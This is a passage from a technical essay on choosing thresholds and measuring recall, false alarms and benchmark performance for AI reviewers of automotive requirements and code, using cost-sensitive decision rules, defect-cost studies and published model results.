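Daniel Berry, who studies requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, calls a task "hairy" if people find it easy on a small scale and unmanageable on a large one, such as looking for contradictions in thousands of requirements. He too argues, in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (2026), that recall matters significantly more than precision when such a task is part of developing a critical system. His journal paper *Empirical evaluation of tools for hairy requirements engineering tasks* attributes this to people needing more help finding the right answers than rejecting wrong ones.

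Berry's *Requirements for Tools for Hairy Requirements or Software Engineering Tasks* goes further, arguing that a tool with less than 100% recall may be useless because someone has to repeat the whole task to find what it missed. This argument applies to tools that replace human review, and would rule out any language model for that role. Under NVIDIA's conditions, engineers read every requirement anyway, so an AI reviewer that finds 80% of the defects can still help them.

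### When a suspected defect is worth reporting

Suppose an AI reviewer estimates that a requirement is defective with probability *p*. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_MD the cost of a missed defect. If the reviewer reports its suspicion, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it reports nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_MD. Reporting is cheaper when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_MD).

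*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for any system that sorts cases into two classes, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the same derivation in a few lines. If a missed defect is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a defect is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. The reviewer should then report a defect even when the probability that there is none is almost 99%. Similarly, Elkan notes that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

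The two costs must be measured from the same baseline, which Elkan warns is easy to get wrong. A correct report also takes time, because an engineer has to check it and fix the defect. C_MD is therefore only the additional cost of missing the defect instead of reporting it. If checking and fixing a defect takes one hour now and would take five hours later, C_MD is four hours.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its code reviewer. According to its alignment blog, it puts precision first and raises recall only as far as it can while keeping the reviewer reliable. It wants the expected saving from a finding to exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. This leads to the same threshold, provided C_FA includes the checking time. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a bug in a throwaway script would waste 25 minutes, the threshold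 is (10 + 5)/(25 + 5), or 50%. If a wrong braking limit would waste 100 hours, it is 15/6,005, or 0.25%. OpenAI and NVIDIA can both be right, because they review different kinds of work.

### Two settings for 10,000 requirements

The rule applies to one suspicion at a time, but a company usually chooses a setting for the whole tool. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requirements are defective and that the company can choose between two settings:

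| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Share of sound requirements flagged | 2% | 15% |
| Defects reported | 160 | 190 |
| Missed defects | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms | 196 | 1,470 |
| Precision | 45% | 11% |

Setting B finds 30 more defects and raises 1,274 more false alarms, about 42 for each extra defect. It is better only if a miss is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the errors total 40 × 100 + 196 = 4,196 units under setting A and 10 × 100 + 1,470 = 2,470 under setting B, where a false alarm counts as one unit. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, setting A is better, with 996 units against 1,670.

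The threshold rule gives the same answer. Setting B adds 1,304 reports, of which 30, or 2.3%, are correct, which is above the 1% threshold for a ratio of 1 to 100 and below the 4.8% threshold for 1 to 20. Since 2.3% is an average, some of the added reports probably have less than a 1% chance of being correct, and a setting between A and B might be better than both.

The result also depends on how many defects there are. If only 50 of the 10,000 requirements were defective, the same change of setting would find 7.5 more defects on average and raise about 1,294 more false alarms, or 172 for each extra defect found. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the frequency of defects has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. A team that writes better requirements should therefore accept fewer false alarms, if nothing else changes.

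Berry treats the rarity of defects as a reason to favour recall. The two views are compatible, because rare defects also take longer to find by hand. Avoiding this longer search roughly offsets the additional false alarms if the company would otherwise search manually, but there is no such saving if it would otherwise leave the defects in.

### What a late defect costs

Many engineers would say that a ratio of 42 is easy to reach, because late fixes are famously expensive. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), a NASA study of systems such as large spacecraft and military aircraft, sets the cost of fixing a requirements error at 1 if the team finds it during the requirements phase. The cost rises to 3 to 8 in design, 7 to 16 in manufacturing, 21 to 78 in integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. McConnell's *Upstream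 Decisions, Downstream Costs* cites Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio for a factor of 50 to 200 between early and late correction. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021), from It Will Never Work in Theory, checked four undergraduate textbooks and found that all of them taught an exponential increase in cost.

Some of the best-known figures for the cost of fixing bugs late have almost no evidence behind them. Articles commonly credit an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" with a chart that shows late bugs costing up to 100 times as much as early ones. According to *Rubric*, an online note on the history of these ratios, the textbook reference leads to course notes from 1981, and there is scant evidence that the institute existed. The newsletter Computer Things says that the study doesn't exist. SICPERS's *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development* calls a similar table "completely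 false". Its writer had printed the table in his own book and later examined the data.

Boehm's curve, from his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, rests on real projects, but these were large systems of the 1970s and the data points are unpublished. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation to this book or related work. They also checked the nine earlier "studies" listed in a table in the NASA paper. Only Boehm's used real project data in the way the table implies, and several others were made-up examples. NASA's own multipliers are separate from that table, although one of the three methods behind them used a hypothetical project.

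Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, with more than 47,000 logged defects. For defects that originated in the requirements, they report these times to find, fix and check one defect:

| Activity in which the team removed the defect | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Unit test | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
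| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

They found no consistent or substantial increase. But the times vary so much that a test can easily miss a moderate one, and the figures for the last two activities are two to three times those for review. The data are strong evidence against a factor of 100 before delivery, but not against a factor of 2 or 3. The Shape of Code's *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) also found evidence against a large increase. In 7,000 defects from one project, the time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a defect found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later.

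A carmaker can't simply adopt these figures. The typical project lasted two months and produced about 4,200 lines of code. All the projects used a disciplined method for removing defects early, and the data stop before delivery. Although the sample includes aviation and medical device projects, Menzies and colleagues say they have no evidence either way about high-assurance software. A late change to a safety requirement also means redoing analyses, tests and approvals, which probably makes it more expensive than a late change to a web shop. The closest case Menzies and colleagues cite is a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes took about twice the effort of changes to the implementation and tests. McConnell (2001) reports a factor of 10 between requirements analysis and system test at Hughes Aircraft.

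Another problem with the multipliers is that they compare a late fix with an early fix, whereas the cost premise compares a missed defect with a false alarm. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, setting B is worthwhile only if avoiding a miss is worth more than about 10.6 hours of work. By the medians of Menzies and colleagues, finding a requirements defect in system test instead of review adds 11 minutes of work, which is far below that threshold. If an early fix takes an hour, NASA's multipliers for integration and test give 20 to 77 extra hours, which is well above it. Whether rework alone justifies setting B therefore depends on which figures a company accepts.

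The case is stronger for defects that reach customers. If an hour of engineering costs €100, a false alarm costs €25 and the break-even cost of a miss is about €1,060. If recalling a car model costs €10 million, a miss reaches break-even with only a 1 in 9,400 chance of causing a recall, even without counting injuries. These amounts are only illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A missed defect is far more expensive than a false alarm if it has a realistic chance of reaching the road and doing harm there, but it may not be if an ordinary test will expose it.

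### Different thresholds for different defects

Most of the 200 defects in the example could not injure anyone, so it makes little sense to apply one threshold to all of them. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case, as a bank loses more by approving a large fraudulent payment than a small one. The same rule then gives a separate threshold for each kind of defect. With assumed costs, the thresholds might look like this:

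| Suspected defect | Assumed cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording in a requirement for diagnostic logs | 5 | 17% |
| Wrong default volume for the radio | 20 | 4.8% |
| Contradictory time limits for the reversing camera | 100 | 1% |
| Missing emergency exemption in the braking requirement | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Using setting B for safety-related requirements and setting A for the rest saves a great deal of work. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requirements are safety-related and have the same defect rate as the rest. The reviewer then raises about 323 false alarms, compared with 1,470 if setting B is used throughout. It still misses only one of the 20 safety-related defects. It misses 36 defects in the other requirements instead of 9, which the company can accept if later tests find them cheaply.

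But the sorting depends on correct integrity levels. These should come from the engineers' hazard analysis, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested often rated hazards too low. Even a correct level applies to the requirement, so it doesn't show how serious a particular defect is. A spelling mistake in an ASIL D requirement is harmless, while a wrong memory limit in the radio software could disturb a safety function on the same computer.

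Very low thresholds are also hard to apply literally, because a reviewer would need probabilities accurate enough to distinguish 0.05% from 0.2%. Ling and Sheng describe a method that needs only a correct ranking. The company sorts suspected defects from most to least likely and uses examples with known answers to choose the cut-off.

### False alarms that damage a correct requirement

The calculation so far counts only the time a false alarm wastes. A false alarm can also affect safety if an engineer acts on it, as Di Miscio and Saracino acknowledge in their risk table. They do not say how often this happens, but its effect on the argument is easy to calculate.

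Let *c* be the cost of the time spent on a false alarm and *D* the cost of a defect that stays in the specification. Let *h* be the share of false alarms that lead someone to put an equally serious defect into a sound requirement. A false alarm then costs *c* + *hD* on average, and setting B is better only if

30*D* > 1,274(*c* + *hD*).

If *h* is zero, *D* has to exceed 42*c*, as before. If *h* is 1%, the additional false alarms create about 13 new defects, and *D* has to exceed 74*c*. Once *h* reaches about 2.4%, setting B creates as many defects as it removes, and no value of *D* makes it worthwhile. This is a problem for the argument, because a higher cost of injury raises the cost of the new defects as well as the missed ones.

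A company can keep *h* low by treating every change made in response to an AI report as a new requirement, which a colleague must check against the safety goal and approve. If engineers make a harmful change after 5% of false alarms and the colleague stops nine out of ten of these, *h* falls to 0.5% and the break-even cost is 54*c*. High recall is still the better choice for serious defects at that level. But the second approval also takes time, and a company that skips it because there are too many reports loses the protection when the most changes need checking.

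### Comparing injuries with working hours

Some engineers will object to the calculation because it weighs a possible injury against minutes of work. Elkan allows non-monetary costs, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness. But the formula works only if both costs are in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many hours of work an injury is worth.

Choosing a setting means weighing time spent on false alarms against missed defects, even if nobody does the calculation. A company that chooses setting A over setting B has declined to spend about 10.6 hours on false alarms for each additional defect found. Giving injury infinite weight doesn't work, because the threshold then falls to zero, the tool flags all 10,000 requirements, and the engineers are back to reviewing everything without guidance.

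Alternatively, a company can set a minimum recall for defects that could injure someone, then choose the setting that meets it with the fewest false alarms. This resembles how safety standards use integrity levels, and the company doesn't have to put a price on an injury. The minimum still implies a price, however, which becomes visible when someone proposes raising the minimum from 95% to 99%.

Teams can often compare the two settings by their effect on safety, without putting a monetary value on injuries. Checking the 1,274 additional false alarms takes about 319 hours, which engineers could instead spend reading requirements that the tool did not flag. Berry (2022), in *Evaluation of Tools for Hairy RE Tasks*, recommends measuring the two times needed for this comparison: how long a person takes to judge one item and how long to find one real defect by hand. If engineers find a comparable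 defect every 8 hours, they would find about 40 in 319 hours. Setting B finds only 30, so setting A with more manual reading protects more people. If they need 12 hours per defect, they would find about 27, and setting B is slightly better.

### Whether one more review is cheap

Di Miscio and Saracino argue that the remaining false alarms are acceptable. A false alarm makes someone review a requirement, which takes little effort if the requirement has been reviewed before and is useful in itself if it hasn't. They also list ways to reduce false alarms, including better model selection, prompt tuning and having several models vote.

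The argument is convincing for a single alarm. At 15 minutes each, the 1,470 alarms of setting B take 368 hours, or 46 working days, to review. Ten engineers could finish in less than a week, and many safety projects could spare that time once. But requirements change, and a company may run the reviewer again before every release. If the tool raised the same alarms for 12 releases, reviewing them would take about 550 working days. The tool should therefore store each dismissal with the version of the requirement it applies to, and not raise the alarm again until the requirement or something linked to it changes. Even brief reviews can also do harm if the number of alarms makes engineers careless.

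False alarms should rarely be useful at NVIDIA, where engineers are supposed to review every requirement themselves, so a false alarm normally just makes them repeat a review. If many alarms fall on requirements that nobody has read, the missing reviews are a bigger problem than the reviewer's precision. The benefit then comes from reading those requirements, and the company could get it by assigning unread requirements to engineers directly.

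Taken literally, the argument also justifies flagging everything. Elkan shows that this is the best policy if a false alarm is no worse than correctly raising no alarm. An AI reviewer has a purpose only if each additional review has some downside.

### Rejecting a generator's work

A false alarm about an engineer's requirement leaves the requirement in place unless someone changes it. But when the AI reviewer acts as an acceptance gate, deciding whether a generator's output may proceed, a false alarm rejects good work.

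Meta uses a gate called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) for code changes. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the gate reviewed more than 535,000 changes and let more than 331,000 into the code. In *RADAR*, terencecho writes that a gate lets bugs through if it approves too much and doesn't help if it approves too little. Vaughan reports that the accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes reviewed by people. That comparison is biased in the gate's favor, because the gate is designed to accept low-risk changes and leave the others to people.

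If people have to review everything the gate rejects, a false alarm is at least as burdensome as before and uses up the time that the generator was supposed to save. If the generator tries again instead, a false alarm uses only some computing time, which strengthens the case for high recall. Suppose 20% of a generator's drafts are defective. With setting A as the gate, 4.9% of the accepted drafts are defective, and the generator needs about 1.2 drafts for each acceptance. With setting B, only 1.4% are defective, and it needs about 1.45 drafts. The extra quarter of a draft is a small addition for removing over two-thirds of the defects that remain with setting A.

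Retrying is less safe when the task is hard. If 90% of the drafts are defective, setting B accepts 8.5% of all drafts correctly and 4.5% wrongly, so about a third of the accepted drafts are defective despite the 95% recall. A share of 90% is plausible, given how many attempts Kirchner and Knoll's small model needed. Many of the accepted drafts then have defects that the gate is bad at detecting. Repeated rejections suggest that a task is hard, so a company should limit the number of attempts and have an engineer write the requirement once the generator reaches the limit.

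## Tuning an AI reviewer and measuring what it misses

Settings A and B for the 10,000 requirements were assumptions. A company can choose setting B only if its reviewer can reach 95% recall without flagging more than about 15% of the sound requirements. That depends on how well the model separates defective requirements from sound ones.

### The curve of recall against false alarms

Suppose the reviewer gives every requirement a suspicion score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds reports, which raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound requirements that the reviewer flags. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve that runs from 0% on both axes, where the reviewer reports nothing, to 100% on both, where it reports everything. Settings A and B could be two points on the same curve. If a reviewer flagged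 requirements at random, its recall would equal its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so its curve would be a straight diagonal.

Changing the threshold moves the reviewer along its curve of recall against false-alarm rate. To get more recall at the same false-alarm rate, the company needs a better reviewer, one whose whole curve is higher. For example, if the model receives the braking requirement without its safety goal, it scores a limit of 8 about the same as the correct limit of 5, so no threshold can separate them. Supplying the safety goal can make the scores differ enough for a threshold to work.

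Gaining the last few points of recall adds a great many false alarms when the model can't recognise the remaining defects. Suppose it can't distinguish the 10 defects that setting B misses from sound requirements. If the company lowers the threshold until the reviewer flags half of all sound requirements, it catches about 4 of the 10 by chance and gets 3,430 more false alarms. That is more than 800 for each additional defect caught, compared with 42 in the step from setting A to setting B.

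A tool can therefore achieve high recall simply by reporting many findings. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), which tests tools that look for security weaknesses in autonomous-vehicle software, checks for this by moving each tool's findings to random lines within the code the tool had reported on. The number of findings in each file stays the same. Only recall above what these randomly placed findings achieve is evidence that the tool can locate a weakness.

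### Tuning a model that gives no reliable probability

A language model normally returns text, not a score. An engineer can ask it for a percentage, but the findings it rates at 70% may be right far more or far less often than that. The percentages can still help rank the findings if a test shows that findings with higher percentages are right more often. Otherwise, a company has to tune the reviewer indirectly.

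The simplest way to adjust how much an AI reviewer reports is to change its prompt. Asking for anything that might be a defect should produce more reports than asking only for what the model can prove. OpenAI used a more direct control with CriticGPT, its 2024 model for criticising code. The model generated several critiques, and OpenAI selected one by a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each additional problem it raised. A larger bonus led to more detected bugs but also more invented ones.

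A better prompt can also reduce false alarms without lowering recall. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tests AI code reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. It compares a plain prompt with a tool that arranges the code changes and asks for findings under separate headings, such as tests and security, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for both. The tool's recall was 23%, against 21% for the plain prompt, and it raised about half as many false alarms (1.10 per pull request instead of 2.28).

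Checklists and narrower tasks address a different weakness, the model's tendency to stop after its first findings. In the same benchmark, this tool found 38% of the defects in pull requests with one defect, but only 9% in those with five or more. It averaged about 1.3 suggestions per pull request, so it had little chance of finding five defects. A checklist counters this by requiring a verdict on every item, such as "Does the requirement state when the limit does not apply?"

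*Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (Unterbusch and Vogelsang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on a very narrow task, using 1,266 requirements from Mercedes-Benz. Each requirement contained a vague word such as "certain" or "appropriate", and the model had to decide whether the word made the requirement ambiguous. For example, "certain crash levels" is a defect if nobody has defined the levels, whereas "the appropriate audio output of the selected occupants" is clear from its context. Test engineers at the company had labelled the requirements, half of which were defective.

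| What the model received | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 99.7% | 57% | 74% |
| 20 labelled examples to draw on | 90.2% | 63% | 52% |
| The same examples, with a reason for each label | 97.2% | 68% | 46% |

The model in the first and last rows also wrote its reasoning before each verdict. Without examples, it was barely more useful than a word search, since it flagged three-quarters of the harmless cases. With examples that included reasons, it caught 16 fewer of the 633 defects and raised about 180 fewer false alarms, which could be a move along the same curve of defects caught against false alarms. But the version with reasons also caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms than the version with labels alone, which is possible only on a higher curve. The researchers had a model draft the reasons from the correct answers and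 then edited them, so engineers working under time pressure might supply worse ones. Wu and colleagues found that written reasoning made hazard ratings worse, so a company has to test the technique on its own task.

Retrieved context helps if it contains what the model lacks. *SWR-Bench* analyzes 100 false alarms and attributes 48 to a failure to consider the surrounding code. In one, the AI warned that a variable might have the wrong type, although the same change had set the type. But more text alone is not enough. Another tool in the benchmark added the raw output of static analysis programs to a plain prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, false alarms rose from 2.28 to 6.42 per pull request and recall fell slightly.

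Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is of little use for tuning. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 review the same requirements 100 times at each of five temperatures. Its median recall varied between 32% and 40% with no clear trend. The results varied about as much between runs at the lowest temperature as at the highest.

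### Repeated runs and voting

Because the output varies, a company can run the reviewer several times and combine the results. For example, three runs might each have a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, with independent errors. If the company reports everything that any run flags, it misses a defect only when all three runs miss it, so recall rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, but the false-alarm rate also rises, to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If it reports only what at least two runs flag, recall is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6%, and the same formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

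For 10,000 requirements with 200 defects, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Defects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 |
| Any of three runs | 99.2% | 14.3% | 198 | 1,398 |
| Majority of three runs | 89.6% | 0.7% | 179 | 71 |

The number of runs that flag a requirement works like a suspicion score, and the voting rule sets the threshold. Di Miscio and Saracino list voting among their ways to reduce false alarms, and in this example a majority vote both reduces them and raises recall. But it raises recall only for defects that a single run finds more than half the time. If each run had a 33% chance of finding each defect, a majority vote would lower recall to about 25%, while reporting everything flagged by at least one run would raise it to 70%. A company that wants high recall from a weak reviewer should therefore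 not use a majority vote.

Repeated runs help less in practice because they are not independent. Suppose the model never recognises 15% of the defects and finds each of the others 94% of the time, which again gives a recall of 80% per run. Three runs together then find 85% of the defects, instead of the 99.2% expected from independent runs, and a hundred runs would find no more. A majority vote also fails to remove a false alarm if the model misreads the same phrase every time.

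In *SWR-Bench*, one run of Gemini 2.5 Flash found 14% of the defects. Ten independent runs would together have found about 78%, but when the model merged ten of its own reviews into one, recall was 30%. Part of the difference may be due to the model dropping correct findings as it combined the reviews. Judging by the published scores, precision stayed at about 17%, so false alarms roughly doubled along with recall. The merged review is still a useful gain for a company that wants higher recall and has the capacity to check the findings.

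A second pass also differs from another independent run. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which used 30 pieces of work with known errors, a single review found 28% of the errors with 26% precision. Adding a second pass lowered recall to 23% and precision to 21%.

### Reference sets and planted defects

To measure recall, a company needs to know which defects exist. One method is to have experts build a reference set by labeling real requirements as sound or defective, then compare the AI's reports with the labels. For Shefa and colleagues' set, three evaluators separately judged every requirement against each quality criterion, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

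Experts overlook defects too, so recall and precision measured against their labels can be wrong. Suppose a set contains 50 defects and the experts label 40. If the AI finds 30 of those 40, its measured recall is 75%. If it also finds only 2 of the 10 that the experts missed, its true recall is 32/50, or 64%. Measured recall is therefore too high if the AI tends to miss the same defects as the experts. Measured precision can be too low, because the test counts real defects that the experts missed as false alarms.

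Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose an evaluation for AI support in the safety analysis of medical devices. They would treat the experts' analysis as a fallible baseline for review and record disagreements. They also want unpublished or newly built cases, because a model's training data may have included public examples and their answers. Companies have plenty of unpublished requirements, including old ones whose defects were found in later tests or on the road. Those defects are especially valuable because human reviewers missed them at least once.

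The other method is to plant defects, as in the test of human reviewers. The company then knows the right answers and can produce as many cases as it needs, but a language model may not be a good source of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of research papers, warns that a model may plant the kind of error that other models detect easily. Recall on those errors could overstate recall on the ones that experts care about. The benchmark also can't measure precision, because a report about an unaltered passage may be a false alarm or may point to an error that was already there.

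Whichever method it uses, a company has to keep the cases it uses for tuning separate from those in the final test. If engineers rewrite the prompt until the AI reviewer finds all 40 defects in a set, they have shown only that the prompt works for those 40. Unterbusch and Vogelsang took the examples they gave the model from one part of their data and measured its performance on another.

### How many defects a test needs

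An AI reviewer that finds all 60 planted defects may still miss others. If its miss rate were 5%, it would find all 60 with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The test can therefore rule out a miss rate above about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not one of 3%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the reviewer has to find about 300 defects without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect test is 3 divided by the number of defects. If the reviewer misses one defect, a 1% bound requires a test with about 470.

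The bound applies to the mixture of defects in the test. If the 60 defects are ten each of six kinds, the ten missing exemptions support only the claim that the reviewer misses fewer than about 26% of defects of that kind. A company that worries mainly about one kind of defect needs hundreds of examples of it or must accept a much weaker claim.

The cases also have to be different, because sixty copies of the braking requirement with slightly different limits mostly test one skill. Repeated runs don't replace additional requirements either. Shefa and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, but the published rates imply that only one of their 13 requirements had this defect. The runs therefore show that the model reliably misses that one, but give little evidence about whether it would miss other unnecessary requirements.

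### Matching the AI's reports to known defects

If the reviewer gives a yes or no for each requirement, a program can count the hits. But many reviewers write free text, so someone has to decide whether "the permitted deceleration seems high" refers to the known defect "limit should be 5, not 8". Some tests match findings to defects by location instead. *LLMSec-AV*, for example, accepts a finding within 10 lines of a known weakness in the same file. This is objective and takes little effort, but a finding about the unit of measurement on the line with the 8 would count as a hit even if it missed the wrong limit.

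Another possibility is to measure how similar the AI's text is to the expert's. Di Miscio and Saracino's slides name three measures to use with a "golden data set", meaning one with trusted answers: ROUGE, BERT and a judge. ROUGE counts shared words. For the requirement "The cruise control shall not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared", its single-word version gives these scores, where 1 is a perfect match:

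| Text compared with the requirement | Meaning | ROUGE score |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence without "not" | Opposite | 0.96 |
| The same sentence with 8 instead of 5 | Wrong limit | 0.92 |
| "Cruise control must keep deceleration at or below 5 metres per second squared" | Same | 0.54 |

The two dangerous versions score far higher than the correct paraphrase. BERTScore, presumably what the slides mean by BERT, handles paraphrases better. It represents each word by numbers that reflect its meaning in context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. But nearly every word in "shall brake harder than 5" closely matches a word in "shall not brake harder than 5", so the missing "not" has little effect on the average. Di Miscio and Saracino write that traditional metrics "mis-score safety-critical nuances", and they want several layers of measurement.

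In *SWR-Bench*, three people chose the better of two reviews in 1,000 pairs. BLEU, another word-overlap score, agreed with their choices less than chance would, with a coefficient of about −0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because older models that imitated the short, informal comments of human reviewers got high BLEU scores while finding few defects.

An AI judge, a language model that assesses the reviewer's output, can recognise a paraphrase and notice a missing "not". It works better when given a precise question. A judge that checked which known defects each review had found agreed with human choices at 0.53 to 0.62, about as closely as people agreed with each other. A judge that marked each review out of ten reached only 0.31 to 0.45. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports the same pattern for newer judges, with 0.67 to 0.73 for matching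 known defects and 0.55 to 0.60 for general scores.

The judge can also make mistakes, and a lenient one inflates recall. If it accepts "the limit may need clarification" as a match for "the limit is wrong", the company counts the defect as found, though the report might not lead anyone to correct the 8. A judge based on the same model as the reviewer may make the same errors. Engineers should check all of the judge's decisions on the most dangerous defects and a sample of the rest. They can also test the judge with sentence pairs like those in the table before relying on its counts.

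### Measured performance on requirements

Shefa and colleagues' test is close to the task of NVIDIA's reviewer. They took 13 requirements from a NASA design competition for a mechanism that moves a mass on the International Space Station. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed them 100 times each, with the project description and definitions of the quality criteria but no worked examples. The experts' labels contain about 30 defects. These are the median results for six of the models:

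| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | +23 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% | +22 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 26% | +14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 20% | +7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15% | −15 points |

(The paper's abstract credits the best Anthropic model with a recall of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, but according to the detailed results, the 47% belongs to GPT-5.)

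Random flagging would give a difference of zero, so GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than chance on this task. It was the newest OpenAI model in the test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally far above the diagonal. GPT-5 reported more and found more, so a company that values recall would prefer it, but its higher recall doesn't show that it understands requirements better. Precision was 39% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.7.

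The kinds of defect matter more for safety than the totals. A requirement is correct here if it accurately reflects the higher-level requirement it came from, so the braking limit of 8 is a correctness defect. The published rates imply nine correctness defects, and Claude Opus 4.7 found at most one of them in any run. It also raised no false alarms about correctness, so it hardly reported this kind of defect. It did better on ambiguous wording, where it typically found half of the defects but wrongly flagged a third of the clear requirements.

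Shefa and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound because the test covered only 13 requirements and the models worked with a single general prompt. They also tested 20 requirements that engineering students without training had written in 20 minutes. The defects in these were more obvious, and GPT-5 found 61% of them with a precision of 97%. A company that tests its reviewer on poor drafts will therefore overestimate how it performs on polished ones. The group has since developed a requirements assessor with built-in systems engineering knowledge, described in *MARQ* (2026). That paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 looked for conflicts, ambiguities and inconsistencies between requirements, with a precision of 41% to 61%.

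The 97% recall on the Mercedes-Benz requirements looks much better, even though GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025. The narrow task probably explains much of this, because the model was told which word to examine and what to decide. The 68% precision would not carry over to ordinary work, because half of the requirements in the set were defective. With 200 defects in 10,000 requirements, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give about 194 correct reports and 4,500 false alarms, a precision of 4%. Unterbusch and Vogelsang warn that their set contains an unusually large share of difficult cases, so the false-alarm rate in practice may be lower.

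### Measured performance on code and assurance cases

*SWR-Bench* compares AI code reviews with the changes that human reviewers had requested. Half of its 1,000 pull requests needed such changes, and the other half had no known problems. GPT-5 had the highest recall of the 16 models tested with the same tool, finding 36% of the requested changes, and 15% of its reports matched a requested change. For changes that affect what the program does, rather than its style or structure, recall was 65% and precision was again 15%.

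The recall for functional defects is encouraging, because these defects are more likely than style problems to cause injury. Precision is low partly because a correct report counts as a false alarm if the human reviewers overlooked the defect. The selection of pull requests may also inflate the models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the requested changes from the discussions, and the benchmark kept only pull requests for which three extractions agreed, before people checked a sample. The agreement requirement probably made changes that a language model finds hard to understand more likely to be excluded.

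Results for assurance cases are less informative. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, used four models to review four assurance cases, including ones for a lane management system and an infusion pump. One of the researchers rated 960 AI reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, because there was no public set of correct answers for calculating recall or precision. With detailed instructions, the models scored well on informativeness, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" as lacking evidence.

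Such ratings can't reveal misses, because a review can be clear and useful and still omit the most dangerous gap in the argument. The method in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) has the same limit, because it rates the objections that a model raises against an assurance case. Two findings suggest that the misses are considerable. Yu and colleagues compared the marks that the four models gave to the same cases and found agreement close to chance. The models also sometimes failed to list all the duplicate identifiers in the infusion pump case, although the instructions asked for this and an ordinary program could do it without error.

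### What is known about NVIDIA's reviewer

NVIDIA does not appear to have published recall or precision figures for DCCC-SRS. Di Miscio and Saracino describe how they want to tune and measure it but give no results. The tool may well do better than the general models in Shefa and colleagues' test, since it retrieves related requirements and uses specialised agents for different checks, but neither feature guarantees an improvement. In *SWR-Bench*, a tool with two cooperating agents had lower recall and precision than a plain prompt to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

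None of these tests shows a reviewer at setting B, with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 15%. The only recall above 95% came from a search for vague words, which also flagged almost half of the harmless cases. To show that tuning can make DCCC-SRS report the defects it now misses, NVIDIA would have to publish its recall and false-alarm rate at two or more settings, measured on requirements not used for tuning. It would also have to give the results separately for each kind of defect, because a reviewer could have a high average by finding every vague word and still miss the incorrect braking limit.

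## How false alarms change the way engineers review

An AI reviewer that reached setting B would still only report defects. Engineers have to read the reports, recognise the correct ones and repair the requirements. In the example of 10,000 requirements, 160 of 356 reports are correct under setting A, and 190 of 1,660 under setting B. If engineers act on 95% of the correct reports under setting A, they fix 152 defects. To fix as many under setting B, they must act on 80% of the correct reports (152 of 190). At 70% they would fix only 133, after reading more than four times as many reports.

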